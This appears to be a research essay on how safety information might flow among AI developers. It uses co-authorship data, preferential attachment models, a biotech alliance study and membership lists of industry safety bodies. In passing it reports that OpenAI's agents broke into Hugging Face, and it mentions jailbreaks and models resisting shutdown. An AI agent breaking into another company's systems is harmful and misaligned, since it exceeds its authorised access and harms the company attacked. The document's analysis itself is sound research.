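The share is still 86.4% with shuffled labels, so the connections between almost any two groups of the same sizes drawn from these authors would depend on a few people to nearly the same extent. The concentration is real, but it comes mostly from the general shape of the network and hardly at all from the divide between safety and ethics. Removing 200 authors lowers the share by 37 points in the actual network, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired ties. Roytburg and Miller's own figures therefore don't support their claim that the connections are extremely fragile and decay far faster than in the null models.

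The distances between authors also suggest a modest divide. Five steps or fewer separate 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are assigned at random. But the figure for pairs of ethics authors is only 15.0%, so ethics authors are on average closer to safety authors than to one another. At seven steps, the separation between the fields is no longer statistically significant.

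### Missing papers and missing employers

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they lack peer review and partly because many later appear as conference papers and would be counted twice. This leaves a large gap in their coverage of safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the newest safety work often comes out as preprints and blog posts, and they added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Their set has 3,555 papers up to July 2025, about half from each field. A language model rated how far each paper engages with the other field and combines the two, and 95.4% fell into the disengagement category.

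That figure measures what papers discuss, not who wrote them together, and a paper can fall into this category just by keeping to its subject. A paper on bias in hiring software, for example, has little reason to discuss models that resist being shut down. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the ratings can't distinguish a refusal from a narrow topic.

Even a collection of every preprint would miss research that companies hold back. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recounts a Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Researchers there also found it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in the company's products. Such work often contains safety information, so records of joint papers probably have their largest gaps in the research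 most relevant to safety warnings.

Roytburg and Miller sort authors into safety and ethics by topic, not employer, so a paper by safety researchers at two rival companies counts as a tie within the safety field. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that companies' own safety papers concentrate on alignment (making models behave as intended) and testing, with little on policy and governance. Most company authors probably fall on the safety side. If so, the divide mainly separates them from academics who study ethics. News of a jailbreak could then spread quickly among the safety teams of competing companies, while an ethics researcher's evidence of discriminatory behaviour takes longer to reach any of them. This is a guess, since neither study tracked how information spreads.

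### Country

Calculating r for developers requires choosing a trait to sort them by, and country is the obvious candidate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China overtook the UK in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of US authors on AI safety papers and has stayed ahead. A large majority of the US papers have no foreign co-author. The series leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it can't show how recent tension between the US and Chinese governments has affected collaboration.

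In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) found that joint US-China papers became more numerous but stayed below the number expected by chance. They compared the number of joint papers for each pair of countries, in almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, with a null model that keeps, on average, each country's number of partner countries and total number of collaborations. The US-China shortfall has grown more significant since 2000. This is consistent with each country being a leading partner of the other, because both collaborate on so many papers overall that chance alone would produce that result.

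Rivalry is one possible explanation for the shortfall, but there may be others. Gallo and colleagues found that Europe's most productive countries, such as France, Germany and Italy, collaborate more than expected with smaller neighbours but not with each other. Countries that produce many papers may have less need of a large partner.

Falling shares of international papers are even harder to interpret. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a decline in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between China and the US. However, *The Securitization of Science* (2026) shows that China's share of internationally co-authored papers fell in all 20 subject categories it examined between 2018 and 2022, by 17.3 percentage points in psychology and 2.7 in engineering. Restrictions on sensitive technology would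 be unlikely to produce that pattern. Chinese researchers were publishing many more papers with each other, which lowers the international share even if nobody avoids foreign partners. The growth in domestic papers doesn't explain the shortfall that Gallo and colleagues found, because their null model starts from each country's international collaborations.

These studies count papers by researchers of all kinds, most of whom don't work for a leading developer. Warnings can still reach developers in different countries even if researchers in those countries tend not to write papers together. In 2025, for example, the CERT Coordination Center notified DeepSeek and OpenAI on the same day about two jailbreaks.

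### Former colleagues and views on risk

Staff moves can also show which companies are close to each other, but the result depends on how a study defines a tie. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) links two firms if either has hired at least one AI worker from the other in the past five years, and records which one hired from the other. By that rule, nearly all large AI companies would probably be linked to each other. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) looks at consecutive jobs and counts a move only if the two employers have different parent companies. This would exclude transfers between Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, because Alphabet owns both.

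More recently, the data firm Zeki used public information up to August 2026 to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. According to Nolan, 60% of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to three competitors (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). These numbers seem to fit the description in *Pathways to AGI* (2026) of the organisations that develop the most advanced AI as "deeply insular".

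They may only reflect where the jobs are. Few employers need people who can train the largest models, and Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 152% a year, compared with 27% at DeepMind. Showing a preference for Anthropic would require comparing the 25% with Anthropic's share of all hiring for such jobs. Pay also matters: Fortune (2026) reports that young laboratories such as Thinking Machines struggle to match larger companies' cash offers, which would send staff to the same few employers whether or not those employers resemble each other.

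The evidence that colleagues move together is better, though it consists of individual cases. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that one or two important hires can lead to more, and a major departure can lead to others. But colleagues may leave for the same reason without influencing each other. DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors to other projects over the preceding year, and 13 of the 29 people who wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper have now left.

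Views on risk are hard to separate from these personal connections. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Fortune (2025) treats his move as a sign that Anthropic's commitment to safety attracts researchers. But Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so people at the two companies probably knew each other already, which could also have made the move easier. One case can't show whether views on risk or personal connections mattered more.

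The idea that staff moves help companies warn each other is also conjecture. Someone who changes employers may keep friends at the old company and so could reach the right person quickly in an emergency. These contacts may well matter more than anything the person remembers. DeepMind, for example, reportedly bars some researchers from joining competitors for six to 12 months, and in that time it may fix many of the flaws they knew about.

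### Size and open weights

Only reasoning, not data, supports the idea that developers work mostly with others of similar size and openness. Large developers have security teams that can receive a confidential report and act on it, so other large developers may find them easier to deal with than a firm of thirty people. Developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can't withdraw or repair copies that others have downloaded. A better filter for incoming requests does little for them once someone runs the model without it, but a way to train a model to refuse would help them a great deal. Developers that keep their weights private can use both. Each group therefore has some reason to talk mostly to its own members, although a jailbreak that works on both kinds of model gives them a reason to talk to each other.

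To test these ideas, a researcher would label each developer, choose one kind of tie (such as testing contracts with the same firm) and calculate r. The small number of companies would leave a wide margin of error. The traits also overlap, since many prominent developers of open-weight models are Chinese and several of the largest developers of closed models are American. If those two groups had few ties to each other, r alone wouldn't be enough to tell whether nationality, openness or size had kept them apart.

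## Do well-connected organisations gain new partners faster?

Homophily can explain which organisations work together, but not why a few have many more ties than the rest. A common explanation is preferential attachment, in which organisations gain new partners because they already have many. If this happens among AI developers and their outside testers, early entrants will tend to keep their lead, and later ones will find it hard to join the exchanges where warnings first circulate. Several other processes can produce the same unequal pattern, and telling them apart requires records of when each tie began.

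### A model in which ties attract ties

Barabási and Albert (1999), in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, proposed the standard model. A network starts with a few nodes. At each step a new node arrives and forms m ties to m different existing nodes. If kᵢ is the degree of node i, the chance that the newcomer picks it is its share of all the degrees in the network:

Π(kᵢ) = kᵢ / Σkⱼ

In the eight-node example the degrees add up to 16, so a newcomer with one tie has a 4/16 chance of picking A, the same chance of picking B (both have degree 4), and a 1/16 chance of picking D (degree 1). If it picks A by chance, the total rises to 18, because a tie has two ends. A's chance of attracting the next newcomer then rises from 25% to 28% (5/18), while B's falls from 25% to 22% (4/18).

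The model also predicts how fast a node's degree grows. After t steps the network has about mt ties, and therefore 2mt tie ends, of which node i holds kᵢ. Each of the m new ties reaches it with probability kᵢ/2mt, so it gains kᵢ/2t ties per step on average. For a node that joined at step tᵢ, this gives

kᵢ(t) = m√(t/tᵢ)

By step 100, a node that joined at step 4 has 5m ties on average, and one that joined at step 25 has 2m. By step 400, they have 10m and 4m. The older node still has two and a half times as many ties, but its lead has grown from 3m to 6m. In this model, hubs are old nodes, and a newer node can overtake them only by luck.

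A node has more than k ties if it joined before step m²t/k². Since nodes arrive at a steady rate, m²/k² of them did so, and about one node in a hundred has more than ten times the minimum number of ties. The share of nodes with exactly k ties is then

P(k) = 2m²/k³

This is a power law, a distribution in which doubling k always divides the share by the same number, here eight. Barabási and Albert found power laws with exponents between 2.1 and 4 in links between web pages, film actors' joint appearances, scientific citations and a US power grid.

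Both parts of the model are necessary. If newcomers choose at random, very large hubs practically never appear. If no new nodes arrive but existing ones keep adding ties, every pair eventually has a tie. The leading AI developers are closer to this second case. Fifteen companies form only 105 pairs, and a company with ties to the other 14 cannot add any more. The model fits testing firms, start-ups and research groups better, since new ones can keep arriving.

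### Estimating the preference from dated ties

In *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks*, Jeong, Néda and Barabási (2003) showed how to check the model's central assumption. They recorded every node's degree at a starting date, followed the network for a short period, and noted the starting degree of each node that gained a tie. The period has to be short because a node's chance of gaining a tie depends on the total number of ties, which keeps changing.

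The counts need to be divided by the number of nodes with each degree. Suppose 16 newcomers join the eight-node example and choose partners exactly in proportion to the nodes' starting degrees. The five nodes of degree 1 together gain five ties, while A gains four. But each of the five gains only one tie, a quarter of what A gains. Counts for the few nodes of high degree are very erratic, so Jeong and colleagues added up the rates from the lowest degree upwards and fitted a curve to the running total.

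They assumed that the rate is proportional to k^α and estimated the exponent α. The Barabási–Albert model has α = 1, and when α = 0, degree makes no difference. They found α to be about 0.95 for citations to physics papers, 1.05 for connections between the networks that make up the Internet, 0.79 for co-authorship in neuroscience and 0.81 for film actors. Collaborators therefore preferred well-connected partners, but less strongly than the model assumes. The table shows how α changes a newcomer's choice in the eight-node example. Its last column draws on *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* (Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, 2000), which solved the model for different exponents.

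| α | Chance of picking A (degree 4) | C (degree 3) | D (degree 1) | If growth continues for a very long time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | No very large hubs |
| 0.8 (sublinear) | 22.5% | 17.9% | 7.4% | Hubs, but fewer very large ones than a power law implies |
| 1 (linear) | 25.0% | 18.8% | 6.3% | Hubs of all sizes, following a power law |
| 2 (superlinear) | 34.8% | 19.6% | 2.2% | One node tied to nearly all the others |

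Jeong and colleagues also measured newcomers' ties separately from new ties between existing nodes. In the actor network, newcomers' preference was sublinear, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. The chance that two existing actors who had never worked together would make a film together rose roughly in proportion to the product of their degrees. By that rule, a new tie between A and F in the example is four times as likely as one between D and E. Ties between existing members far outnumbered newcomers' ties, and the same is probably true among established AI companies.

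The strength of the preference for well-connected nodes also differs between types of network. Kunegis, Blattner and Moser (2013), in *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks*, compared, for 47 online networks, each node's degree when 75% of the ties had formed with the number of ties it gained afterwards. In six of the seven types of network, the exponent relating the two was consistently above 1 or consistently below it. An exponent from co-authorship or web links is therefore weak evidence about testing contracts.

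### Why a snapshot is not enough

Inferring preferential attachment requires the dates of links, because a power law in the degrees at a single moment is not enough. Krapivsky and colleagues modelled networks in which nodes gain links at a rate proportional to their degree raised to an exponent. For exponents between about 0.8 and 1, the predicted numbers of nodes with each degree hardly differ up to a degree of 1,000. They compared the model with data on 783,339 scientific papers, the most cited of which had 8,904 citations. A sublinear exponent of about 0.86 could account for that maximum, but so could a rate that is linear for well-cited papers.

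Superlinear growth can look the same. *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment* (Krapivsky and Krioukov, 2008) found that a single node takes over only in the very long run. Until then, a superlinear model can match the structure of a real network such as the Internet, if it also includes constraints such as how densely the hubs connect to each other. A network without a power law may still have grown by preferential attachment, since *A Preferential Attachment Paradox* (2017) argues that preferential attachment combined with growth can produce a log-normal distribution instead. With only ten or twenty AI developers, there are too few data points to tell these distributions apart.

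### Quality, introductions and calculation

Even data that record when each tie formed can mislead, because well-connected organisations may gain partners faster for reasons other than their connections. One such reason is quality, which network researchers call fitness. Suppose there are 100 testing firms. Each year, 50 good firms each have an 80% chance of winning a contract, 50 weak firms each have a 20% chance, and past contracts don't affect clients' choices. In the first year, 40 good firms and 10 weak ones win. In the second year, 68% of those winners win again, compared with 32% of the firms that lost. An analyst who couldn't observe quality would conclude that winning the first contract had more than doubled a firm's chances.

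Quality and popularity can also work together, and *Connectivity transitions in networks with super-linear preferential attachment* mentions models that include both. Separating their effects requires a measure of quality from before the ties formed. Kunegis and colleagues cite a study in which new biotechnology firms attached to older and "fitter" firms, meaning more successful ones. But success may come from having good partners, so it isn't an independent measure of quality.

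Another rival explanation is closure, the tendency of organisations that share a partner to form a tie. Suppose a newcomer asks one of the eight organisations, chosen at random, to introduce it to one of that organisation's partners, also chosen at random. The newcomer is introduced to A 32% of the time and to D only 3% of the time. This favours A more than the Barabási–Albert rule does (25% and 6%), although no organisation compares degrees or prefers a popular partner. A has more partners who can introduce it, and two of them, D and E, have no other partner to suggest. *Emergence of Global Preferential Attachment From Local Interaction* (2009) addresses the general idea that local contacts can generate a preference across the whole network.

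Organisations may also choose partners by weighing benefits against costs. Economists model network formation as a game in which firms form ties that benefit them and drop those that don't. Suppose a newcomer gains one unit from each organisation it can hear from directly or through one intermediary, and each tie costs 3 units in legal work, staff time and disclosed secrets. A tie to A or B brings news from five organisations, for a profit of 2. A tie to C yields a profit of 1, and a tie to any of the others yields a loss. Once the newcomer has a tie to A, adding B would bring news from only two more organisations, which is less than the 3 units the tie would cost. The newcomer therefore connects to one hub and forms no further ties.

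But the hub has to agree. A would gain only one unit from the newcomer and give up the same 3, so it would refuse unless the newcomer compensated it or knew something valuable. For AI developers, the main drawback of a tie may be the secrets it exposes. A tie with a close competitor could reveal more useful information than a tie with a university, so a developer may turn down the best-connected partner because it is a competitor. Simple preferential attachment models leave out such refusals.

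### Biotechnology, 1988–1999

Biotechnology has a long record of ties between organisations that compete but also need each other. *Network Dynamics and Field Evolution* (Powell, White and colleagues, 2005) followed 482 biotechnology firms and more than 2,300 partners, including drug companies, universities, investors and government institutes. The firms formed 7,314 ties during the study, 81% of them with first-time partners, and 4,703 ties ended.

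The study tested four explanations for how the firms chose partners. Under cumulative advantage, the best-connected partners attract the most new ties. Homophily here includes a preference for partners that resemble a firm's earlier ones. Trend-following means copying the kinds of tie that dominate the field. Multiconnectivity, as Powell and colleagues call it, is a preference for partners connected to many different organisations by several independent routes.

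For each tie, the researchers compared the partner a firm chose with the others it could have chosen at the time. They estimated how much each characteristic changed a potential partner's odds of being chosen, while allowing for the other explanations. An odds ratio above 1 means that the characteristic raised those odds, and a ratio below 1 means that it lowered them. The table gives the main results for cumulative advantage.

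| Effect on the odds of each additional | New tie, two biotech firms | Repeat tie, two biotech firms | New tie, biotech firm and other organisation | Repeat tie, biotech firm and other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie the partner already has | 1.042 | 0.996 (not significant) | 0.917 | 1.007 (not significant) |
| Year the partner has been in the network | 0.947 | 0.867 | 0.807 | 0.865 |
| Earlier tie between the two | – | 1.389 | – | 1.262 |
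| Year since the two first worked together | – | 0.742 | – | 0.862 |

A partner's existing ties helped only when two biotechnology firms worked together for the first time, where ten additional ties raised the odds by about half. For new partners of other kinds, such as universities or investors, ten additional ties cut the odds by more than half. Each additional year in the network made a partner less attractive in all four cases, the opposite of what the Barabási–Albert model predicts for older nodes. Young biotechnology firms were more drawn to well-connected partners than mature firms were.

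Hubs may still have been attracting partners despite these results. The analysis also allowed for how deeply each partner was embedded in the densely connected part of the network, and well-connected organisations tend to be deeply embedded. Some of the effect of having many ties may therefore have been counted as multiconnectivity, the explanation that Powell and colleagues favour. The US National Institutes of Health, a major research funder, was the most active partner in the network, and its central position surely owes a lot to its budget. Of the 20 estimates based on differences between organisations, only three strongly supported homophily and 17 went against it.

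Some hubs also lost their position. Kodak was among the largest nodes in 1988 but soon left the centre of the field. Johnson & Johnson left it too, then returned in the late 1990s by buying two well-connected biotechnology firms. An organisation can thus acquire many ties in one transaction, without any partner having chosen it for its popularity. In earlier work, Powell and two colleagues found that older firms with few ties were the most likely to fail, so looking only at surviving firms overstates how much early entry helped firms gain many ties.

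### 21,572 research alliances

A larger but less detailed dataset covers 21,572 publicly announced research and development alliances among 13,936 organisations in many industries between 1984 and 2009. *Newcomers vs. incumbents* (Garas, Tomasello and Schweitzer, 2014) sorted these organisations into layers using a k-core method that gives extra weight to repeated alliances. The method produced only 17 layers, although the best-connected firm had 336 partners. Many firms with numerous partners lay outside the core because their partners had few other ties. *Network embeddedness indicates the innovation potential of firms* (Vaccario, Verginer and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the same alliances, found that firms closer to the core filed more patents the following year, even after allowing for their earlier patents and number of partners.

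With the weighting, the core includes Apple, IBM, Microsoft, Sony and other large companies, but without it, the core consists of 17 mostly smaller software firms such as Arbortext and SoftQuad. One large consortium may have created the unweighted core, because Garas and colleagues counted all members of a consortium as tied to each other. One paper with many authors can create a core in the same way.

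Garas and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that newcomers follow simple preferential attachment. Newcomers would have to know how many alliances every firm has. Established firms can handle only so many partners, and they may not want a newcomer. The data also show a mild tendency for firms with similar numbers of partners to work together (r = 0.166), whereas simple preferential attachment mostly ties small firms to large ones. Some of that tendency probably comes from consortia, since each member of a consortium of twenty is tied to 19 others that also have at least 19 partners.

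Firms moving towards the core mostly chose partners about as central as themselves. After reaching their most central position, they chose more partners from the periphery. This could be a strategy, if former partners have become competitors and start-ups have new ideas. It could also happen because a firm at the centre has hardly any more central partners to choose from. Randomly rewired networks in which every firm kept its number of partners showed the same trend, with a smaller gap between the two periods. The test comparing them gave p = 0.056, which Garas and colleagues treat as a clear difference although it is above the usual 5% threshold.

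They then simulated firms that never change strategy. Each firm had a fixed level of activity and fixed probabilities of choosing newcomers or established firms. Newcomers, for instance, formed 75% of their ties with established firms. The simulation reproduced the shift towards peripheral partners, because newcomers kept approaching firms that had become central. Strategy therefore isn't needed to explain the shift, though firms may still have one. The result also doesn't count against preferential attachment, since the simulated firms chose among established partners in proportion to their degree. The firms that ended up in the core were mainly those that had been highly active from the start, which an outside analyst would find hard to distinguish from fitness.

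Newcomers account for only about 12% of core firms' alliances, compared with almost 40% for firms at the outer edge, although the paper concludes that core firms tend to prefer newcomers. Its data better support a preference for less central firms, most of which already had alliances. A small AI start-up might likewise have to work with other small organisations before a large developer becomes interested.

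### What this suggests for AI

Nobody appears to have estimated an attachment exponent for AI developers or their evaluators, so the following is inferred from other industries. Before an outside evaluator can test an unreleased model, the developer has to check the evaluator's security, agree on confidentiality and arrange access, while the evaluator adapts its tools. Tests that involve classified knowledge, such as weapons design, also require staff with security clearance. Most of this preparation is done for the first contract, which gives the developer a reason to hire the same evaluator again.

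Some of these investments, such as cleared staff and general-purpose tools, can help an evaluator win another developer's business, which raises its degree. Others, such as software written for one developer's internal systems, only strengthen the existing tie. Biotechnology firms were more likely to return to a partner after each earlier tie, while a partner's ties to other organisations increased its chances much less consistently. If AI testing works the same way, it will produce long-lasting pairs of developers and evaluators more readily than one dominant evaluator. The comparison is limited because biotechnology firms had thousands of potential partners, whereas few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. Irregular's work for four large developers is consistent with preferential attachment, but also with skill, introductions or a lack of alternatives.

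Industry bodies don't grow by preferential attachment. A seventh member of the Frontier Model Forum would add one inferred tie for each of the six existing members, however many ties they had elsewhere. Founding members do have an advantage, because they control admission and can decide what a newcomer must pay, promise or already be able to do. Someone who fitted an attachment exponent to the resulting network could mistake an admission rule for a preference for popular partners.

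How to get warnings to more organisations depends on the cause. If the cost of a first contract keeps new evaluators out, a government could help by paying for clearances or shared testing tools. Those payments would do little if developers return to the same evaluators because those evaluators are better, and they would do nothing for a company that can't meet a consortium's entry terms.

### The data a test would need

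A useful dataset would record when each contract, membership or joint project began and ended, what it was for, and who proposed it. It would also list the other organisations available at the time, as Powell and colleagues did, and ideally any refused offers. To allow for fitness, it would need a measure of each evaluator's skill from before its first major client, such as its results on a common set of test problems. It would also need to record shared partners and former colleagues, so that an analyst could allow for introductions.

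Researchers can easily neglect the dates when ties end. Garas and colleagues never removed a tie, so old firms look well connected long after their alliances have ended. Vaccario and colleagues counted only alliances from the previous three years, because earlier research had found that alliances typically last about that long. Start dates can also be wrong. If a developer names its evaluators only when it releases a model, the public record will show several contracts starting on the same day, although one evaluator may have won its contract because of an earlier contract with another developer.

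The best evidence would come from ties an organisation gained for reasons unrelated to its quality or its contacts. For example, a government might assign evaluators to developers by lottery. If the evaluators assigned to a large developer later won more clients than the others, the tie itself would have helped them. It might have done so through what they learned on the job, though, rather than through their new prominence.

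The small number of dated choices will limit any such test. With choices like those in the eight-node example and a true exponent of 1, twenty dated choices would estimate the exponent with a standard error of about 0.36. That is enough to show that some preference exists, but not whether it is sublinear, linear or superlinear. Distinguishing an exponent of 1 from 0.8 would take about 250 choices, and there will probably not be that many from contracts for testing the leading models for years. Adding smaller developers and university groups would help if they choose partners the same way as the large companies.

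## Is there a core among today's AI developers?

Developers rarely publish their contracts with testers, but industry bodies and the organisers of public pledges name their members. In early December 2026, those lists pointed to a small core of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But counting one more list or one fewer can drop Meta from the core, add Amazon and Microsoft, or shrink the core to two companies.

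No published study appears to have measured core-periphery structure in frontier developers' exchange of safety information. Researchers would need records of who sent what to whom, which the companies keep confidential. The available substitutes are membership lists, joint papers and commercial contracts.

### Five lists of members

The Frontier Model Forum has six members. The Forum's *Membership* lists three conditions for joining: evidence that a company can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, a proven commitment to safety and security, and willingness to contribute to the Forum's mission. So far only members have exchanged safety information through the Forum, but it is working to include other frontier companies.

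Six companies also signed the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI. The list does not include Amazon or Microsoft.

Governments and companies signed the Paris call, a declaration on AI safety and security, on 9 November. The Canadian Prime Minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds three governments but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI of Japan, without explanation. BetaKit also counts ten companies and notes that Google and Meta did not sign.

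Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The alliance develops and shares tools for AI safety and cyber defence. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, now runs it. According to Tech.eu, the alliance's website lists more than 100 companies, including Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI.

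The last body is only a plan. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, it is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the three hope to launch it by early 2027. No launch had been confirmed by early December.

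| Company | FMF | White House Accord | Paris call | Open Secure AI Alliance | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Amazon | Yes | – | – | ? | – |
| Nvidia | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| SpaceXAI | – | Yes | – | ? | – |
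| Mistral AI, Hugging Face | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Sakana AI, Synthesia | – | – | Yes | ? | – |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI | – | – | – | ? | – |

A question mark means that Tech.eu doesn't mention the company as either a member or an absentee. The table uses a broad definition of "developer". For example, it includes Hugging Face, which mainly hosts other people's models, and Synthesia, which makes software for producing videos.

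### From lists to ties

Analysts project this affiliation network into ties between companies by recording a tie between every two members of each body. A body with n members yields n(n − 1)/2 ties.

The FMF and the Accord yield 15 ties each and the Paris call yields 45, for a total of 75. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both the FMF and the Accord, so their six ties repeat. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to both the FMF and the Paris call, so their three ties also repeat. That leaves 66 different ties among 15 companies, out of a possible 105. The planned Authority would add three ties, all between companies already tied to each other.

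By this count, Anthropic and OpenAI have ties to all 14 other companies and Microsoft has ties to 12. Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia have nine each, while Google and Meta have only seven each. The largest group of companies that all have ties to one another is the ten Paris signatories. Taken at face value, this projection is misleading, because it places Synthesia, which makes video software, closer to the centre of the industry than Google.

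Adding the Open Secure AI Alliance makes the problem much worse. If it has 120 members and every pair counts as a tie, whether or not they have ever spoken, it creates 7,140 ties, compared with three for the planned Authority. Dell, a member of the alliance, would have at least 119 partners, while Anthropic would still have 14. The Linux Foundation is vetting more applicants, and Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy said there were "hundreds and hundreds" in the queue. Admitting 300 of them would raise the number of ties from 7,140 to 87,990.

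The standard remedy is to make each tie weaker the larger the body behind it. Newman proposed the usual rule for joint papers, and it works the same way for memberships. The weight of the tie between companies i and j is

wᵢⱼ = Σ 1/(n − 1), summed over all the bodies to which both belong

Each body then adds 1 to each member's total, split equally among that member's ties to the other members. A tie counts for 1/5 through the FMF or the Accord, 1/9 through the Paris call, 1/119 through an alliance of 120 members, and 1/2 through the planned Authority.

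| Pair | Bodies shared now | Weight now | Weight if the Authority starts with three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–OpenAI | 3 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| Anthropic–Google, Google–OpenAI | 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Meta with Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Microsoft with Anthropic or OpenAI | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Google–Microsoft | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Anthropic–Cohere | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
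| Dell–Nvidia | 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

A core now appears, made up of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Leaving aside the alliance and the planned Authority, the average weight is 0.42 between two of these four companies, 0.11 between one of them and one of the other 11, and 0.06 between two of the other 11. These averages fall in the order that Yanchenko and colleagues require of a core. Including the alliance changes them very little.

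A company's total weight is the number of bodies it has joined, so Microsoft scores 3 with the alliance included, the same as Anthropic. Only the weights of individual pairs show that Microsoft's third unit is spread over more than a hundred companies. The weighting also rests on the assumption that members divide their attention equally. It doesn't reflect what a body does, so the FMF and the Accord, with six members each, count the same.

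The weight of each tie also depends on who counts as a member. The Canadian list of Paris signatories has ten companies, six governments and four civil society organisations, including LawZero, which the researcher Yoshua Bengio leads. A tie between two companies is worth 1/9 if only the ten companies count and 1/19 if all 20 signatories do. If only companies count and Sakana AI is left out, as in the Dutch version, nine ties disappear and the other 36 rise to 1/8.

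### How far the core depends on the lists

The core here means the largest group of companies in which every two share at least two bodies. This rule makes it easier to compare different choices of lists. The table shows the results for several combinations. Two of them include further lists, one from an event in December 2026 and one from a pledge in 2024.

| Lists counted | Largest group |
|---|---|
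| FMF, Accord and Paris call | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| FMF and Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| FMF and Paris call | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Accord and Paris call | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| FMF, Accord, Paris call and Dumfries House launch | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| FMF, Accord, Paris call and 2024 pledge | All six FMF members |

The Dumfries House Principles are industry-backed guidelines that King Charles III presented at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI attended the launch. Counting attendance at a reception as a membership is hard to defend, but doing so is enough to replace Meta with Amazon and Microsoft in the core.

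The 2024 pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit. The 16 companies that signed it promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their models. They included all six FMF members, so counting the pledge puts all six in the core.

Anthropic and OpenAI are in the largest group in all six cases, while Google drops out in two and Meta in three. The unknown memberships of the alliance could matter more than any of these changes. If all the Paris signatories other than Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the alliance, each pair of those eight companies would share two bodies, and the eight would form a larger group than the original four. Their ties would still be weak, with a weight of about 0.12 per pair.

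Chance could also produce some of the overlap. If the six signatories of the Accord were drawn at random from the 15 companies on the first three lists, four or more would belong to the FMF about 12% of the time. Adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI to the pool lowers this to about 5%, but Chinese companies could hardly have signed a White House accord. Both figures are rough, since the 15 companies are in the pool only because they joined something. With so few companies, four shared members are weak evidence that the same firms seek each other out.

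The lists give clearer evidence of a divide. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI) belong to the FMF or the Accord but did not sign the Paris call. Seven smaller companies signed only the Paris call. In none of the 35 pairs between these groups do both companies belong to the same one of the three bodies. Only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI share a body with companies in both groups. The alliance also connects the two groups, because Nvidia, Mistral and Hugging Face all belong to it.

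### Chinese developers

No Chinese developer is in the FMF or signed the Accord or the Paris call. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Zhipu AI among the signers of the 2024 pledge, alongside Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. This gives Zhipu a tie with a weight of 1/15 to each of them. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, joined the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes open standards for AI agents and had 305 members in October. Membership gives Ant Group 304 partners in a raw projection, but each of those ties has a weight of about 0.003.

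International lists understate how connected Chinese developers are to each other. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments from China's AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body. Those signatures create 136 pairwise ties that a table of mainly Western bodies leaves out. A fuller table might show two cores, one American and one Chinese, with very few ties between them.

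### Signing a statement and exchanging findings

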